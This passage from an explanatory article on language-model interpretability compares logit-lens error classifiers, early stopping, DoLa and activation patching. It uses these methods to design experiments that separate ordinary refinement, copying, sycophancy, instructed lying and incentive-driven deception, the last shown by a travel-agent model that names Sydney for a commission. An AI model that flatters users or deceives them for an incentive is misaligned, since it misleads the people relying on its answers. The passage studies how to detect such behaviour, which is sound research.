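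The early lead may not reflect knowledge either. Liu scored only descriptions of dogs, so a lens that favoured "dog" at those layers regardless of the description would also have scored 100 per cent.

### Predicting errors from the layers

A classifier can use the whole sequence of layers instead of a single change of sign. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to predict whether a model's answer was right. At each layer they recorded how spread out the probabilities were, along with the probability and rank of the word the model went on to produce. They gave these numbers to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

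The table compares its accuracy with two baselines. One always predicts whichever outcome is more common, a right answer or a wrong one. The other asks the model how confident it is in the answer it just gave. TriviaQA consists of open-ended trivia questions, unlike the multiple-choice MMLU.

| Model | TriviaQA: common outcome | TriviaQA: asking | TriviaQA: lens | MMLU: common outcome | MMLU: asking | MMLU: lens |
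|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.9% | 78.9% | 78.2% | 60.4% | 60.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 59.9% | 77.9% | 53.8% | 49.7% | 69.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.1% | 63.4% | 77.6% | 54.8% | 54.7% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.5% | 76.2% | 77.4% | 71.7% | 71.8% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7% | 72.7% | 75.1% | 69.2% | 70.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 56.5% | 65.2% | 72.9% | 62.7% | 62.7% | 67.3% |

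Classifiers using the lens did better than always guessing the most common outcome in every case, by 4 to 19 percentage points. On trivia, asking Llama 3 8B worked just as well. The most useful features came from the final layer and measured the model's confidence in its output, so much of the signal is unrelated to reversals. Classifiers given only the earlier layers did better than those given only the last one, but they also had many more inputs.

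Lee and Yoshinaga, in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, tracked the scores of "True", "Yes", "Correct" and their opposites through the layers. They trained a small network on these scores to judge 6,084 statements, always testing it on a subject it hadn't seen. For Llama-3.1-8B, the network was 90.7 per cent accurate, compared with 90.0 per cent for the model's own answers. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was 73.9 per cent accurate, while the model's own answers were barely better than guessing, at 50.8 per cent. They also found that "True" and its synonyms tend to rise earlier than "False", whether or not the statement is true. A correct "False" can therefore follow an early lead for "True", which is another harmless reason for a reversal.

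Damirchi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the change in the residual stream from each layer to the next, at every position, without translating it into words. Trained on science questions from the ARC-Challenge set and tested on eight other sets, it averaged 79.3 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B, against 70.5 per cent for a linear probe on the middle layer. The result depends heavily on the training set. After training on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, their averages on the other sets were 53.0 and 50.6 per cent. It is also hard to explain why the classifier trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9 per cent on BoolQ when the one trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1 per cent.

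Simpler measures, such as the size of each change or how sharply its direction turned, didn't consistently match the model's own accuracy. The changes also weren't always better than the states themselves. A classifier trained on ARC-Challenge that read the raw states at every layer averaged 83.6 per cent on the other sets.

Predicting an error doesn't identify its cause. In the invented example, a classifier could miss all 20 suppressed answers and lose only 2 points of accuracy, because nearly all of its training examples would be ordinary mistakes. It might well miss them, since ignorance tends to make a model unsure, while a model that follows an order to lie can be very confident in its answer. Liu and colleagues trained and tested their error classifier only on questions asked without supporting documents. When they gave Llama 3 8B documents with the right answer replaced by a wrong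 one, its accuracy fell from 71 to 36 per cent. A classifier that had learned to recognise failures of recall could easily miss these errors, because the wrong answer comes from the prompt.

### Stopping early

The simplest way to recover an overridden answer is to take it from an earlier layer. This raised accuracy when Halawi and colleagues put false labels in the prompt, but it is a poor general policy. Suppose someone undid all 212 reversals in the invented example. This would recover at most 16 suppressed answers. If only a tenth of the other 196 reversals were late corrections, it would also break about 20 right answers. (It would recover some answers lost for other reasons too, such as "Ottawa" in a Chinese prompt.)

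Deng measured this risk on short scenarios in ordinary language. Weakening the last layers of Qwen2.5-7B flipped 48 per cent of the answers where the middle layers leaned most towards the wrong option, and none where they leaned least. The last layers also help the model write its answer. In a related test, damage to the model flipped 3 to 39 per cent of answers when Deng compared the probabilities of the full options, but up to 100 per cent when the model had to write the answer itself. So an early layer may contain the right choice even though a model that stopped there couldn't express it.

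### Contrasting late with early layers

A different method, *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), keeps the final layer's predictions but subtracts an earlier layer's. It is based on the idea that a model adds factual knowledge in its later layers. In the paper's example, about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is probable at every layer because it is a plausible city, while the probability of "Olympia", the right answer, grows with depth. Subtracting the earlier layer rewards this growth, so it should favour the right answer.

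If q_N is the final layer's set of next-word probabilities and q_M an earlier layer's, DoLa gives each word x the score

F(x) = log q_N(x) − log q_M(x), if q_N(x) ≥ α · max q_N

F(x) = −∞, otherwise

and then applies softmax to the scores. The condition keeps only words that already have a reasonable probability at the output. Without it, a nonsense word that rose from one in a billion to one in a million would get an enormous score. Chuang and colleagues set α to 0.1, so a word must be at least a tenth as probable as the leader. For each new word, they chose as M the candidate layer whose probabilities differed most from the final ones, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

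JSD(q_N, q_M) = ½ KL(q_N‖r) + ½ KL(q_M‖r), where r = ½(q_N + q_M)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of "Seattle" rises from 20 per cent at layer M to 40 per cent at the output, while that of "Olympia" rises from 3 to 30 per cent. The first probability has doubled and the second has grown tenfold. If no other word passes the threshold, DoLa gives "Olympia" a probability of 10/(2 + 10), or 83 per cent.

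In terms of margins, DoLa replaces the final margin with the final margin minus the early one:

m_DoLa = m_N − m_M

Subtracting the early margin is the wrong correction for a late override. In the Canberra example, the margin was +1.5 at layer 16 and −1.1 at the output. If DoLa picked layer 16, the new margin would be −2.6, and the odds against "Canberra" would grow from about 3 to 1 to about 13 to 1. Adding the early margin instead would give +0.4 and recover "Canberra". But adding it would also undo a late correction. With −2.0 at layer 16 and +1.5 at the output, the sum is −0.5, so neither rule can work for both kinds of reversal.

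Chuang and colleagues reported large gains on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the share of probability on true answers rose from 40.6 to 63.8 per cent. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found that the original evaluation had left out the final softmax when adding up the scores F. This omission can favour or penalise longer answers. With the softmax, the gain in this LLaMA model was about half as large. They then tested ten models, each with the best settings they found for it. The table gives scores without and with DoLa on TruthfulQA and on FACTOR, a test in which a model must pick the true continuation of a news text.

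| Model | TruthfulQA: best answer ranked first | TruthfulQA: probability on true answers | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26 → 32% | 41 → 52% | 58 → 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26% | 37 → 52% | 51 → 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29% | 43 → 44% | 72 → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32% | 49 → 49% | 76 → 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32% | 48 → 48% | 76 → 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25% | 40 → 40% | 67 → 67% |
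| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37% | 58 → 51% | 69 → 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34% | 54 → 54% | 83 → 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35% | 56 → 56% | 85 → 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39% | 63 → 46% | 82 → 82% |

Only the original Llama improved on all three measures. Da Silva and colleagues think this is because, in the models they examined, right and wrong answers both stay near zero and then rise at the same layer. Before that layer, the margin between them carries little information, so subtracting it helps little.

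They also tested two methods on up to 36 models. Both methods condense worked examples into a vector and add it to the model's state. These often failed as well, so a recovery method that works in one or two models may not work in others.

### One question, five prompts

Separating the explanations requires asking the same question under different conditions. "Which city is the capital of Australia, Canberra or Sydney?" can serve as an example of several hundred such questions. Every version of the prompt ends with exactly these words, except that half of the runs name Sydney first.

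| Version | What comes before the question |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Harmless text of similar length |
| False examples | Three questions about Australia's government, each answered "Sydney" |
| User's opinion | "I think it's Sydney." |
| Order to lie | "Answer the next question falsely." |
| Goal | The model plays a travel agent who earns a commission on flights to Sydney, and a customer wants to visit the capital |

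Researchers should keep only questions that the model answers correctly nearly every time in the neutral version, and whose answers it can use. They would then read the margin at every layer and check any reversal with a transplant test. For patching, they would copy the neutral run's state into each of the other runs, one layer at a time, and compute the share of the lost margin that comes back:

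R_l = (m_patched − m_pressured) / (m_neutral − m_pressured)

R_l is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it restored the neutral margin. If the patch is at too early a layer, later layers can still attend to "I think it's Sydney" and change the answer again, so R_l rises at the layers where the prompt has its effect.

*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) reports such a sweep on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the probability of the right answer instead of the margin. The researchers chose 400 exam questions for which the model gave the right answer a probability above 0.8, then showed it three other models' arguments for a wrong answer. This changed 76 per cent of the answers. Patching at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, but patching at layer 14 restored 38 per cent of the lost probability. This rose to 87 per cent at layer 16 and about 97 per cent from layer 18 on. The change was therefore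 complete well before the late layers of this 32-layer model. But in Rana's experiment with forbidden words, the lens readings for runs that avoided the word and runs that used it differed only in the last layers, as expected from a late override. Without the ban, the readings for the two groups looked the same.

The patches should also cover earlier positions, because the last position can otherwise attend to the user's opinion or the order to lie there. Campbell and colleagues, for example, patched the last 25 positions when they studied instructed lies. The neutral prompt also shouldn't contain the answer. Liu restored "dog" almost completely in Pythia-1B by patching three attention layers, but the patched-in states came from prompts with some examples labelled "dog". The patch may therefore have given the model another label to copy instead of recovering knowledge it already had.

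The five explanations make these predictions:

| Explanation | Margin | Patching | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refinement | Reverses in the neutral run too | Neutral states make little difference | Weakening late layers also changes neutral answers |
| Copying | Sydney gains after the false examples, and Perth gains if they say "Perth" | Replacing the states at the examples' answers restores Canberra | Removing heads that attend to those answers restores Canberra |
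| Sycophancy | Sydney gains if the user favours it, but not if the user only mentions it | Replacing the states at the opinion restores Canberra | Removing heads that read the opinion reduces agreement but not copying from examples |
| Obedience | Sydney gains whenever the prompt orders a falsehood, whoever benefits | Replacing the states at the order restores Canberra | Removing heads that carry the order makes the model truthful |
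| Deception | Sydney gains only if the agent earns a commission and the customer doesn't know the answer | Replacing "commission" states with "fixed salary" states restores Canberra | Removing components that respond to the commission restores Canberra but leaves the role intact |

Ablation is the least dependable of the three tests. Liu found that restoring the output of four attention heads recovered 88 per cent of the lost probability of "dog". But switching off the heads that pushed hardest towards "cat" didn't help, and it made the model worse on balanced examples. So a failed ablation doesn't rule out a component as a cause.

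A successful attempt can mislead too, because with only two options, anything that makes "Sydney" less likely puts "Canberra" ahead. Kumarappan and Mujoo reset the internal features that the other models' arguments had changed most. The probability of the suggested wrong answer fell by 22 percentage points, but that of the right answer rose by only 3.5, and the rest went to other wrong answers. Some runs should therefore include "Perth" and "Melbourne" as options too.

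Copying and sycophancy are hard to tell apart because in both cases "Sydney" is in the prompt and the model attends to it. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models gave in at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons. This counts against the idea that training for human approval is the main cause, but it doesn't separate copying from giving weight to other opinions. To test them separately, a user can mention Sydney without offering an opinion ("I flew in from Sydney this morning") or express doubt without naming a city ("Are you sure?" after the model answers "Canberra"). Examples with nonsense labels can test for pure copying. When Liu used five such labels, including "foo" and "vex", four models gave them a combined 42 to 67 per cent of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2 per cent.

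Even if the opinion itself turns out to be the cause, all three tests would give the same results whether the model was flattering the user or honestly updating. Telling the model how often this user has been right would help distinguish the two, because only honest updating should depend on that record.

Sycophancy and obedience can also produce the same internal pattern. Yang and colleagues found that the direction separating true from false statements reversed in the later layers in both cases. But their sycophantic model had been instructed to always agree with the user, so it was also obeying an order. They also tested ordinary errors, using questions the model got wrong at least eight times out of ten. For these questions, the states for true and false statements were harder to separate and showed no such clean reversal. The pattern may therefore help to distinguish a model that changes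 an answer it knows from one that doesn't know the answer, but it can't show why the model changes it.

Obedience and deception are the hardest pair to tell apart. Yang and colleagues report the same patterns when a model plays a salesman with a reason to overstate a product's quality. In the travel-agent version, "Sydney" could lead from the middle layers on, as it might under an order to lie, and the neutral state could restore "Canberra" at the same depth in both cases. A model might also treat the role itself as an order to sell. As with the seller of the faulty car, we can separate the two by changing the incentive while keeping the role. If the agent still says "Sydney" on a fixed salary, the commission doesn't explain the answer.
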